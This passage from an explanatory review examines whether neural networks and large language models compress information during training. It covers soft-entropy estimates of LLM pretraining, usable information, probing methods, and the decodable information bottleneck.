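One network trained on MNIST came close to the ideal that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had described. Its last hidden layer ended training with slightly more than 3.32 bits (log₂ 10) of information, which suggests that the layer had collapsed to about ten patterns, one for each digit. The network's accuracy was 96.8%, so the layer had discarded almost everything except the class.

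This is good evidence that small binary networks lose information during training, but weaker evidence for a separate compression phase. The compression factor is never negative, and it is positive whenever the layer ends below its peak. In all the networks whose paths the paper plots, the peak came in the first epoch. A binary network starts with nearly random patterns, which already have high entropy, so there is little room for the initial rise that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw. In a tanh network with small starting weights, the outputs begin close together in a few bins, so part of that rise may have come from the scale of the weights.

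The timing of compression also varied. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, I(X;T) fell quickly before the network had learned much about the labels, and its final accuracy was only 53.3%. In another, trained on FashionMNIST, the last hidden layer compressed for a while and then regained information until it held about as much as the layer before it. By then it was probably just relabelling that layer's patterns.

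### Accuracy and compression in the binary networks

For each kind of network, Nothnagel and Geiger calculated the rank correlation between I(X;T) at the end of training and accuracy on held-out data. It is 1 if the network with more information is always more accurate, and −1 if it is always less accurate. If compression helps generalisation, the correlations should be negative. The table shows the results for the last hidden layer. An asterisk marks values that are not statistically significant, and a dash means there was no experiment.

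| Network | 12-bit task | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of 10, 8, 6 and 4 neurons | 0.55 | – | – | – |
| Layers of 1024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 | – | −0.76 | −0.36 | – |
| Layers of 50, 10 and 10 | – | 0.38 | 0.77 | – |
| LeNet5, a small convolutional network | – | −0.57 | −0.29* | −0.64 |
| LeNet5 with smaller final layers | – | – | – | −0.26* |
| LeNet5 with final layers of varying width | – | – | – | 0.49 |
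| Bottleneck, with one layer of 2 to 10 neurons | – | 0.68 | 0.86 | – |
| Hourglass, which narrows and widens again | – | 0.78 | 0.60 | – |

Eight of the 14 correlations are significantly positive, meaning that more compressed networks were less accurate, and only four are significantly negative. However, the four correlations for the bottleneck and hourglass networks are weak evidence about training, because these networks differ in the width of an earlier layer. If that layer has only two binary neurons, it can pass on only four patterns, so the later layers must have little information and the network cannot distinguish ten classes, however it is trained. Without these two designs, four correlations are significantly positive and four are significantly negative.

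The correlations also depend on the range of weight decay included. For the LeNet5 network with smaller final layers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 first rose and then fell as weight decay increased. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that the network went from overfitting to a good fit and then to underfitting, where it is too restricted to learn the task. A researcher could then get a correlation of either sign by choosing the range. Nothnagel and Geiger also found that stronger weight decay sometimes increased I(X;T), which they could not explain.

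They suggest that the results are inconsistent because a representation can shrink by losing either irrelevant or relevant information, and I(X;T) falls in both cases. It would be better to compare accuracy with the irrelevant information, I(X;T|Y), which equals I(X;T) − I(T;Y). Both terms are finite in a binary network, and Nothnagel and Geiger had already estimated both, but the paper's correlations use only I(X;T).

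Even a consistent correlation would not show that compression causes generalisation. Within most of these groups, the researchers varied the weight decay, which can affect accuracy and I(X;T) separately. To test for causation, one would need to change the amount of irrelevant information while keeping as much else about the training constant as possible.

### Why a network can generalise without discarding anything

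There is a theoretical reason to expect that removing irrelevant information can help. Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved an upper bound on the gap between a network's loss on its training data and its expected loss on new data. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the bound is

√{[I(X;T|Y) + I(W;S)] / n},

where S is the training set, n is the number of examples in it, and W stands for the weights that compute T. The first term is the irrelevant information in the representation. The second is the information that the weights hold about the training set, which earlier work had already used on its own to limit the gap, as the review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) notes. If both terms fall to a quarter of their value, the bound halves.

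The second term is necessary because a network can compress its input and still have learned nothing general. For example, a network could store every training example in its weights, output the correct label for each, and output 0 for everything else. With two equally common labels, it would be right on all its training data but only half the time on new data. If T is the output, I(X;T|Y) is at most 1 bit, but I(W;S) is very large, so the bound correctly allows a large gap between training and test performance. The tanh network of Saxe and colleagues that compressed and overfitted is consistent with the bound for the same reason.

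Some image classifiers generalise well even though their hidden layers are invertible by design, so the input can be recovered exactly from the activations. Geiger cites them as further evidence that compression is unnecessary. With continuous inputs, the irrelevant information I(X;T|Y) in these layers is infinite, and so is Kawaguchi and colleagues' upper bound on the generalisation gap. An infinite bound is compatible with any gap, including a very small one, so it shows only that this argument cannot guarantee good generalisation for the network. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe controlling irrelevant information as one way to control the gap, not the only one.

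The classifier does discard information, but this can happen entirely in the last step. With ten classes, its predicted label has at most 3.32 bits of entropy, however much information the hidden layers carry. Darlow and Storkey, in *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020), suggest that the layers of invertible networks gradually separate relevant from irrelevant information, so that the final classifier can ignore the irrelevant part. For example, the last hidden layer might put the evidence for the ten classes in ten of its dimensions and the background of the photograph in the others. If the classifier gives the others zero weight, the background doesn't affect the prediction, even though the layer still contains all of it.

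## Language-model pretraining measured as compression

Most of the experiments on the compression phase used small networks that sorted inputs into a few classes. In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) plotted large language models on the information plane. They report that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, goes through the same two phases as training did in the 2017 experiment. They also found that models that compress better by their measure tend to score higher on benchmarks.

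Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* compares a language model to an MP3 file, which leaves out sounds that people can't hear. The training text runs to trillions of words and the model has only billions of weights, so it has to discard whatever doesn't help it predict text. That argument is about how much of the training data the weights retain, whereas the experiments measure how much information the activations contain about the model's current input. A model could store whole books in its weights while its activations keep little information about each token it processes.

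### The soft-entropy estimator

Binning every unit separately, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did, takes too much memory at this scale. With 50 bins per unit, a single 512-token text in the 32-billion-parameter model would require about 8.4 billion numbers. Conklin and colleagues instead used an estimator that Conklin had introduced in a doctoral thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025). It has six steps:

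1. Divide each token's activation vector by its length, so that only its direction remains.
2. Draw 100 random reference directions and compute the cosine of the angle between the activation and each of them. The cosine is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle.
3. Divide the cosines by a small number, the temperature, and apply a softmax, which turns them into 100 positive weights that add up to 1. The closest directions get the largest weights.
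4. Average the weights over all tokens in the sample.
5. Compute the entropy of the averaged weights and divide it by its maximum, log₂ 100 or 6.64 bits.
6. Average the result over all layers.

A result near 1 means that the activations spread evenly over the reference directions. To estimate I(X;T), one repeats the calculation separately for the tokens with each value of X, then subtracts the average of these entropies from the overall entropy.

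The softmax temperature has to suit the number of dimensions. Activations in the 32-billion-parameter model have 5,120 dimensions. In a space that large, nearly all random directions are almost at right angles to any given activation, with cosines typically around 0.014. A softmax of such small numbers would give all 100 directions almost equal weight. Conklin and colleagues set the temperature to roughly 1/√(2d ln 100), where d is the number of dimensions. Here that is about 0.0046, and dividing by it raises the typical cosine to about 3.

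A small example has three reference directions, a temperature of 0.5, and two equally common inputs, A and B, each with one fixed activation. A's cosines with the three directions are 1, 0.5 and 0, and B's are 0, 0.5 and 1. The softmax gives A the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and gives B the same weights in reverse. The average weights are 0.38, 0.24 and 0.38, which have 98.3% of the maximum entropy. A's and B's weights each have 75.8%. The estimate of I(X;T) is therefore 0.983 − 0.758 = 0.225 of the maximum entropy, or 0.36 bits.

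The true value is 1 bit, because the activation always identifies the input. The estimate is lower because the softmax spreads each activation over several directions. It in effect measures how much a reference direction, picked at random according to the softmax weights, reveals about the input. By the data processing inequality, that direction can't reveal more than the activation itself, so with unlimited data the estimate would be a lower bound on I(X;T).

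### Reducing text to tokens, bigrams and trigrams

A language model's input is the whole preceding text, and most long passages occur only once. Conklin and colleagues therefore replaced the input with its last one, two, three or four tokens. They used the same number of following tokens as the output. In "the cat sat on the old mat", the labels at "on" are:

| Width | Input X | Output Y |
|---|---|---|
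| Token | on | the |
| Bigram | sat on | the old |
| Trigram | cat sat on | the old mat |

The activation is always the one at "on", and only the labels change. Conklin and colleagues include more than the next token in Y because later positions can attend to the activation at "on", so training also adjusts that activation to help predict later tokens. Y comes from the text, so the relevance target is the true label, not the model's own prediction.

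Most of the estimates use 10,000 texts from C4, a broad collection of web pages. Conklin and colleagues consider the estimates reliable up to trigrams. They include four-token sequences mainly for reference, because these are too rare to give reliable estimates.

### Two phases, but not in every model

The main experiments follow OLMo2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers released many intermediate versions from pretraining. In the 7-billion-parameter (7B) model, the estimates of I(X;T) and I(T;Y) first rose together. With single-token labels, I(X;T) then fell while I(T;Y) stayed fairly level. This change came as the prediction loss began to flatten. The path looks like a 7 on the information plane, and Bhatia (2026), in *Why the researchers at Cohere and Princeton think AI learns by forgetting*, quotes Conklin making the same comparison in a podcast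 interview. The 32B model also showed the two phases.

With three- and four-token labels, both quantities fell in the second phase. Conklin and colleagues suggest this is because the input and output are both ordinary text. Unlike a photograph and its label, the three words before a point in a text are much like the three words after it, so it's hard to compress one without the other.

The 1B model completed the first phase, then oscillated and slowly moved away from the line that the researchers treat as optimal compression. They conclude that models below 7B have difficulty compressing. However, the results for other model families in their appendix do not fit a simple rule about size.

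| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Late in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.3 trillion | 43 | Still expanding |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.3 trillion | 210 | Compresses |
| OLMo2 1B | 4 trillion | 4,000 | Oscillates and drifts away |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11 trillion | 6,500 | Some compression, but stays further from the line |

The 1.4B Pythia model compressed, but the 6.9B model did not. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data. They describe the 6.9B model as undertrained and suggest that the 1.4B model had less to compress than OLMo2 1B. This is reasonable, but it replaces the claim about size with one about the ratio of data to parameters, and four models from three differently trained families can't establish where the limits lie. Bhatia's article presents the result as a theoretical account of why performance drops off below about 7B, which goes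 well beyond this evidence.

Conklin and colleagues also split the information in the activations by how much context it required, using the chain rule to separate what the current token explains from what each earlier token adds. Most of the information they could measure concerned the nearest four tokens. The 1B model held more information about the current token, and less about its context, than the larger models.

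They suggest that the unexplained remainder is probably information about more distant text, but some of it must come from the softmax. In the example with inputs A and B, the input fully determines the activation, yet only 0.225 of the measured entropy of 0.983 counts as explained. The other 0.758 is blur from the estimator and carries no information about the text.

### Compression and benchmark scores

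Conklin and colleagues then placed 75 finished open-weight models on the information plane, where they clustered near the supposed limit. For 47 of the models, the researchers compared the estimates with average scores on six benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. The table gives the rank correlations. Its first three rows are based on single-token labels.

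| Estimate | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token, I(X;T) | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token, I(T;Y) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Ratio of I(T;Y) to I(X;T) | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Preference information is the estimated mutual information between the activations and a label showing whether human raters preferred or rejected an answer. The estimate uses a different dataset, Tulu, which has one preferred and one rejected answer for each prompt.

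The ratio, which was measured on general web text rather than the benchmark questions, predicted results better than either of its parts. Better models also had relatively less information about the current token and more about the one to three tokens before it. The ratio did not predict scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as those about length and format (correlation 0.07). Preference information did (correlation 0.39). The abstract of *Learning is Forgetting; LLM Training As Lossy Compression* in the conference listing makes the narrower claim that the measures predict scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

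Larger models usually score higher, so size alone could produce such correlations. Conklin and colleagues therefore also computed correlations that control for the number of parameters. These don't account for the quality of the training data, the length of training or the skill of the developers, any of which could improve both the scores and the ratio. Models from the same family also share much of their design and data, so the 47 models provide less evidence than 47 independent ones would. Even with independent models, a correlation of 0.52 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.7.

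The strongest correlation, with preference information, has another likely explanation. Raters often prefer answers because they are correct, so a model that can tell correct answers from wrong ones will separate preferred answers from rejected ones and also do well on benchmarks. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the makeup of the preference data may explain much of preference information's link with knowledge and reasoning scores.

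They also compared Llama and Gemma models before and after post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people like. Preference information rose in the Llama models and in Gemma 3, but showed no clear pattern in earlier Gemma versions. I(X;T) barely changed. They conclude that most compression happens during pretraining and that post-training changes what information the model retains. Showing that better compression *causes* better performance would require training otherwise similar models to compress more or less.

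### Information and geometry

Conklin and colleagues say that their estimates are useful for comparing models on the same sample of text, and do not claim to estimate the true entropy of the activations. This defence is sensible, but it makes the word "forgetting" harder to justify. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the activation at each token almost surely identifies the whole preceding text. It therefore contains all the information about the current token throughout training, whereas the highest estimate among the finished models was only 0.15, or about 1 bit.

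The clustering objection to the earlier experiments also applies here. In the example, the activations for A and B point in directions 90 degrees apart. If training reduces the angle to 30 degrees, the estimate falls from 0.36 bits to 0.06, but the true value is still 1 bit and a later layer could still separate the two inputs perfectly. Adding the same large vector to every activation would also reduce the estimate, because the activations would all point in nearly the same direction, even though subtracting the vector would undo the change.

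A general narrowing of this kind might explain why both estimates fall with three- and four-token labels. It explains the single-token results less well, because there the activations became less informative about the current token but stayed about as informative about the next one. The directions must have reorganised in a way that favours the next token, even if no information has disappeared.

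In the appendices, Conklin and colleagues halved the number of reference directions to 50, used two other datasets, and weighted all labels equally, however common they were. The exact values changed but the two phases remained, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one setting. But none of these checks can distinguish lost information from activations that have moved closer together, because every version measures the same directions. The estimator also ignores vector length. The researchers defend this by noting that cosine measures are standard in language processing, and by citing work suggesting that length mostly reflects how common a word is.

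### The line used as a bound

Deciding whether a model is optimally compressed requires the true bottleneck curve, which gives the highest possible I(T;Y) for each value of I(X;T). Conklin and colleagues could compute this curve only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, so they instead used the line I(T;Y) = I(X;T), on which every bit about the input is also a bit about the output. They call the ratio of the two quantities "optimality", and its ideal value is 1.

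They acknowledge that this line is generally looser than the true curve. In the two-bit example from the first section, the copy with 10% errors has a higher ratio than the exact shape (0.60 against 0.53). Both are on the true curve, so neither could be compressed further without losing relevant information, but the ratio makes both look far from optimal. In a comparison of language models, a higher ratio could likewise mean that a model keeps less information overall, not that it compresses more efficiently.

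A more serious problem is that the line isn't a guaranteed limit once the input has been cut down to a few tokens. The data processing inequality requires T to depend only on X, but a language model's activation depends on the entire preceding text. In "The capital of France is", the current token "is" carries little information about the next token, "Paris". The activation may carry much more because it also depends on "France". T could then hold more information about Y than about this shortened X, giving a ratio above 1. Some of the four-token estimates cross the line. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to sparse data and to how close the models are to the line, but it could also happen with perfect data.

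Sparse data can also push the ratio towards 1. If every trigram in the sample, before or after a token, occurred only once, each input or output label would correspond to one activation. The two estimates would then be identical, and the ratio would be exactly 1 even for an untrained model. The sample has at most about 5 million tokens, so many of its trigrams must occur only once. This may partly explain why models appear closer to the line with longer labels, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to models having to represent tokens in context. It can't be the whole explanation, because the ratio changes between versions of one model tested on the same text. The benchmark correlations in the table should be less affected because they use single tokens.

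### Other measurements in transformers

Few independent studies have tested these results so far. Yu (2025), in *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization*, used a different measure, matrix-based entropy, and found repeated cycles of expansion and compression during language-model pretraining instead of one long phase of each. Yu compared the gradients of the prediction loss and the activations' entropy with respect to the weights. The two gradients repeatedly switched between pointing in similar directions, so that a step that improves prediction also compresses the activations, and pointing in opposite directions, so that such a step spreads them out.

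The two accounts may be compatible. Yu's gradients show the immediate effect of a training step, while the OLMo2 curves connect saved versions of the model that may be thousands of steps apart, so short cycles could occur within a long decline. But the cycles make it harder to regard compression as a distinct phase that starts once the model has learned to predict. Yu also made compression part of the training objective, which minimises the entropy of the activations while keeping prediction as good as possible.

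Researchers in other fields have begun to use the soft-entropy estimator. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) uses it to measure how widely activations spread in networks that solve optimisation problems. This shows that the estimator is easy to reuse, but it doesn't test the claims about language models.

### What a whole-model measure offers an interpreter

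Conklin argues in the essay that large networks are hard to understand from their parts alone, and that interpretability research concentrates too much on individual heads, layers and subspaces. Measuring the whole model takes comparatively little computing. All the experiments in *Learning Is Forgetting* took about 3,600 hours on H100 graphics cards, and an estimate requires only one pass of each text through the model. A researcher could use the curve to find the period when the activations reorganise, and then examine the model's components before and after it.

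Conklin and colleagues also suggest using the ratio to decide when to stop pretraining or which saved version to keep, but they have tested neither use. In the podcast interview that Bhatia reports, Conklin and Hosking argue that such a measure could reveal differences between models with identical benchmark scores. This would be very useful, but the evidence so far consists of correlations with benchmark scores. A convincing test would be to rank models with tied benchmark scores by compression and check whether the ranking predicts which ones do better on new tasks.

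The measure can't explain how a model produces any particular answer. It is averaged over layers and tokens, which hides the layers where a change happened and the words it affected. If information about the current token falls, attention heads might be overwriting it with context, or one large component common to all activations might be masking it, and the curve would look the same either way. Preference information has a similar limit, because a model's activations may separate good answers from bad ones without the model using that distinction when it writes, just as the bracket-matching transformers encoded a nesting depth that they didn't need.

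To find the mechanism, researchers would have to measure each layer separately and then alter or remove the components that seem responsible. Training a decoder to recover the current token from each saved version's activations would answer the simpler question of whether the token has become harder to read or the activations have only moved closer together.

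## Measuring what a limited decoder can recover

Training a decoder to recover the current token from a language model's activations measures how much information that decoder can extract, which may be far less than the activations contain. Some researchers think this is more useful to measure than mutual information. Mutual information stays the same through an invertible layer, even if the layer makes later computation much easier, and it is often infinite in a deterministic network. The amount a limited decoder can extract is usually finite, varies from layer to layer and is easier to estimate.

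### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this idea precise. One first chooses a class V of decoders, such as all linear classifiers. H_V(Y|T) is the lowest average loss, −log₂ q(y|t), that a decoder q from this class can achieve when it receives T. H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss without T. The usable information is the difference,

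I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T).

Every decoder class must include the option of ignoring T, so the difference is never negative. If V contains all possible decoders, the usable information equals I(T;Y). For ordinary classifiers, a smaller class gives the same lower bound on I(T;Y) that variational bottlenecks use. A weak decoder makes that bound a less accurate estimate of I(T;Y), but usable information is defined as what the decoders in V can recover.

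For example, let the input be two fair, independent bits, A and B, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The input determines Y, so their mutual information is 1 bit. A linear decoder computes a score w₁A + w₂B + c and converts it into a probability that Y = 1. To predict Y correctly, it must give low scores to the inputs 00 and 11 and high scores to 01 and 10. But the scores for 00 and 11 add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the scores for 01 and 10. Any improvement on one pair therefore makes the other worse by at least as much, so the decoder does best by always giving Y = 1 a probability of one half. Its loss is then 1 bit, the same as without the input, so the usable information is zero.

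Now add a layer with two ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative.

| A | B | Unit 1: ReLU(A + B) | Unit 2: ReLU(A + B − 1) | Unit 1 − 2 × unit 2 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A linear decoder can now compute Y exactly, and its loss approaches zero as its weights grow. The usable information has risen from 0 bits to 1. The layer's mutual information with Y is still 1 bit, while its information about the input has fallen from 2 bits to 1.5 because it no longer distinguishes 01 from 10.

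Usable information can therefore increase through processing, which the data processing inequality rules out for mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the processing makes existing information more usable without creating new information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted text, but a reader can use only the decrypted text.

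This fits the intuition that the layers of a network make information accessible. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* cites work by Alain and Bengio, who trained a linear classifier on each layer of deep image networks and found that the classes became easier to separate with depth, an improvement that mutual information with the label cannot measure.

Researchers estimate usable information by training a decoder and measuring its loss. Xu and colleagues proved that for decoder classes of limited complexity, the estimation error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. This avoids the exponential sample requirement that McAllester and Stratos found for mutual information, because the estimate does not cover what a stronger decoder could find.

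### Recovering a layer's input from its output

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi used a measure of this kind in their study of input recoverability to test how much of a layer's input a decoder can reconstruct from that layer's output. The target is the input to the layer, not the original image or its label.

The researchers studied convolutional networks, in which each layer applies the same filters to one small patch of its input at a time. A layer with 128 filters of size 3×3 and 128 input channels turns each patch of 3 × 3 × 128 = 1,152 numbers into 128 numbers. The researchers took one patch from each of 40,000 images, applied the layer's weights, normalisation and activation function, and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch from the output. They tested the decoder on patches from 8,000 other images. Because the decoder handles single patches, its size does not depend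 on the size of the image.

Recoverability is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder reconstructs,

R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance).

Xu and colleagues showed that R² is proportional to usable information when V, the set of allowed decoders, contains linear decoders that predict a Gaussian with a fixed variance of ½. The usable information in nats is then R² times the variance of the target.

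Spiridonov and colleagues probed nine networks trained on ImageNet: VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50, GoogLeNet, MobileNetV2, SqueezeNet, AlexNet, DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B0. In seven of them, counting only layers with filters larger than 1×1, recoverability fell from close to 1.0 at the start of the network to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the end. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the last layer.

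A ratio the researchers call effective compression predicts recoverability more consistently than depth does. It is the number of principal components (the directions in which the patches vary most) needed to cover 98% of a patch's variance, divided by the number of outputs. Its rank correlation with recoverability ranged from −0.55 to −0.91 in eight networks (AlexNet has too few layers to analyse). Depth had no significant correlation with recoverability in ResNet50 and MobileNetV2. Four ResNet50 layers of identical shape had recoverabilities of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, and their effective compression was 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6 respectively.

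Much of this correlation follows from using a linear decoder. A linear reconstruction from 128 numbers can vary in at most 128 directions, so it cannot capture more variance than the first 128 principal components. R² must be below 0.98 whenever effective compression is above 1, whatever the weights are.

The layer as a whole may lose less information than low recoverability from a single patch suggests, because neighbouring patches overlap. A 3×3 filter covers most input positions nine times. Across the whole image, a layer with 128 channels in and 128 out usually has about as many outputs as inputs, even though each patch has nine times as many inputs as outputs. A decoder that also received the outputs for neighbouring patches could recover more.

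### Architecture and learning

To find out how much of the loss comes from training, Spiridonov and colleagues repeated the measurement with two other sets of weights for each layer. One set was random, and they trained the other together with the decoder to reconstruct the patches. The patches always came from the pretrained network.

The reconstruction-trained weights had the highest recoverability in nearly every layer, so the layers' shapes allow them to preserve more than they do with pretrained or random weights. Recoverability was usually similar for pretrained and random weights. For this comparison, the researchers added versions of VGG16 and ResNet18 trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, making 13 networks. The average difference, pretrained minus random, ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. In ten networks it was negative,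 so the pretrained weights preserved slightly less than the random ones.

These averages are small because they combine larger effects that partly cancel out. The researchers copied one property of the pretrained weights at a time onto random weights. The singular vectors of a weight matrix are its input and output directions, and the singular values are how strongly it amplifies each one.

| Property copied | Effect on recoverability | Average change in ResNet50 |
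|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors | Higher in 11 of 13 networks | +0.035 |
| Singular values | Lower in all 13 | −0.021 |
| How often each unit is active | Lower in all 13 | −0.022 |
| Normalisation settings | Lower in 9 of the 10 networks that have them | −0.019 |

In ResNet50, the overall difference between pretrained and random weights was only −0.003. Training seems to align the filters with directions in which the input varies a lot, which helps reconstruction. Uneven amplification and frequent zeros make reconstruction harder. No single property accounted for the difference in every network.

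The comparison isolates only the weights of one layer, so it doesn't show that learning hardly matters. Training also shapes that layer's input through all the layers before it. In the last layer of ResNet18, recoverability was 0.93 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.49 after training on CIFAR-100. Averaged over all layers, the gap between the two versions was almost the same with random weights as with pretrained ones (0.057 and 0.060), so it comes from the layers' inputs. This is possibly because a network trained on ten classes has already compressed its deep activations into a few directions, which makes them easy to reconstruct. In that case, high recoverability can mean that earlier layers left little information for the layer to lose.

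Spiridonov and colleagues also compared recoverability with mutual information in simple models where they could calculate both. With Gaussian patches and added noise, the two measures ranked pretrained and random filters in opposite orders in 6 of 16 cases. R² gives most weight to directions with high variance, whereas mutual information counts every direction that the noise doesn't obscure. A detail with 1% of the variance can add at most 0.01 to R², even if it determines the label, so recoverability does not show whether the lost information was relevant.

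### Simple probes or the strongest probe

The main objection to usable information is that the choice of decoder class is arbitrary. In the exclusive-or example, a linear decoder recovers 0 bits from the raw input and a decoder with one hidden layer recovers 1 bit. Spiridonov and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried wider, nonlinear decoders. Before the test, they required that quadrupling the decoder's width change R² by less than 0.01 in at least 80% of cases, but only 63% of cases met that requirement. In layers that compress, wider decoders kept recovering more. The sign of the difference between pretrained and random weights was more stable, staying the same in 18 of 20 cases. But they consider differences below about 0.01 too small to trust, and the average difference was smaller than that in four of the nine ImageNet networks.

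Researchers who study language models have long argued about this choice. They train classifiers, called probes, to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from a model's activations, much as Li and Eisner trained a parser. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) worried that a powerful probe might learn the task itself and reveal little about the activations. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained probes to predict these tags from ELMo's activations. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so a probe has to memorise each word's tag.

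A linear probe predicted the real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random tags with 71.2%. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two accuracies selectivity, and they recommend probes with high accuracy and high selectivity. The linear probe is much better by this standard, with a selectivity of 26.0 points against 4.5, and it is almost as accurate on the real task.

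Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue instead for using the most accurate probe when the aim is to estimate the mutual information between activations and a property. Every probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest one. They see no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations containing the information. They also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which they consider an important part of knowing a language.

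But Pimentel and colleagues' argument also shows why mutual information is the wrong goal for this purpose. They assume that BERT gives different sentences different activations, much as Nikolaou and colleagues later proved for decoder-only models. If so, we know without training a probe that the activations for a whole sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues accept that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT. They recommend studying how easy the information is to extract, and mention Xu and colleagues' work as a possible way to define ease of extraction.

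Their experiments compared BERT's activations with fastText vectors, which represent each word without its context. BERT's activations identify the word, so they cannot contain less information about its part of speech than the fastText vector does. Yet the estimates of this information were higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish they were 0.13 bits lower. The researchers trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best, but even these could not extract everything from a limited dataset, so in practice the researchers too were measuring usable information.

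Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a way to use powerful probes while penalising their complexity. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a model. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next portion in fewer bits, and they repeat this with more and more data until the receiver has all the labels. The total number of bits is small if the probe can learn from few examples, and much larger if it has to memorise each word. The table shows results for ELMo with a probe that has two hidden layers.

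| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 1 the accuracies differ by less than six percentage points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. Voita and Titov report that code lengths were stable across ten probe settings, but accuracy was not. This makes the choice of probe much less important, though the result still depends on how the probe learns.

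Control tasks are still used, and they work best when they test a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a particular hidden state will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. To test this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so position can't be the whole explanation.

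Choosing the decoder class to suit the question is the best answer to the objection that the choice is arbitrary. A linear probe tests what a single linear step could read, and a network with the same architecture as the remaining layers tests what those layers could learn to use. Neither is a good way to show that information is gone.

### A bottleneck on usable information

Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, replaced both terms of the bottleneck objective with usable information. The prediction term becomes I_V(T→Y). The compression term is harder to replace, because a classifier that chooses between "cat" and "dog" cannot output a whole image. Their solution is to give the images within each class arbitrary labels. Some cats get the label 0 and others 1, at random, and likewise for the dogs. Training minimises

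β × (average usable information about the arbitrary labels) − I_V(T→Y).

If no decoder in V can learn the arbitrary labels, none can tell one cat from another. The compression term is therefore a version of the irrelevant information, I(X;T|Y), limited to what decoders in V can use. In practice, one decoder learns the real labels while three or four others with the same design learn arbitrary ones. The encoder is trained to help the first decoder and hinder the others.

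Dubois and colleagues proved that if the input determines the label and this bottleneck reaches its ideal solution, every decoder in V that fits the training data as well as possible will also do as well as possible on new data. To test this on CIFAR-10, they froze each encoder and trained new classifiers on its output. They also searched for the worst case, a classifier that fits the training data but does badly on the test data. The table gives the test loss, where lower is better. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes would give a loss of about 2.3.

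| Method used to train the encoder | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 4.62 | 10.23 |
| Dropout (switching units off at random) | 1.49 | 1.90 |
| Variational information bottleneck | 1.76 | 1.82 |
| Usable-information bottleneck, same decoder class | 1.38 | 1.41 |
| The same, with a larger decoder class | 1.74 | 1.94 |
| The same, with a smaller decoder class | 1.47 | 1.54 |

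The method did best when the decoders in the compression term matched the classifiers that would later use the representation. That set-up suited the theory, but in ordinary training the method did slightly worse than dropout. In another test, the researchers pasted handwritten digits over the photographs. As β increased, a classifier became less accurate at reading the digits from the representation, so the bottleneck was removing irrelevant information without having labels for it.

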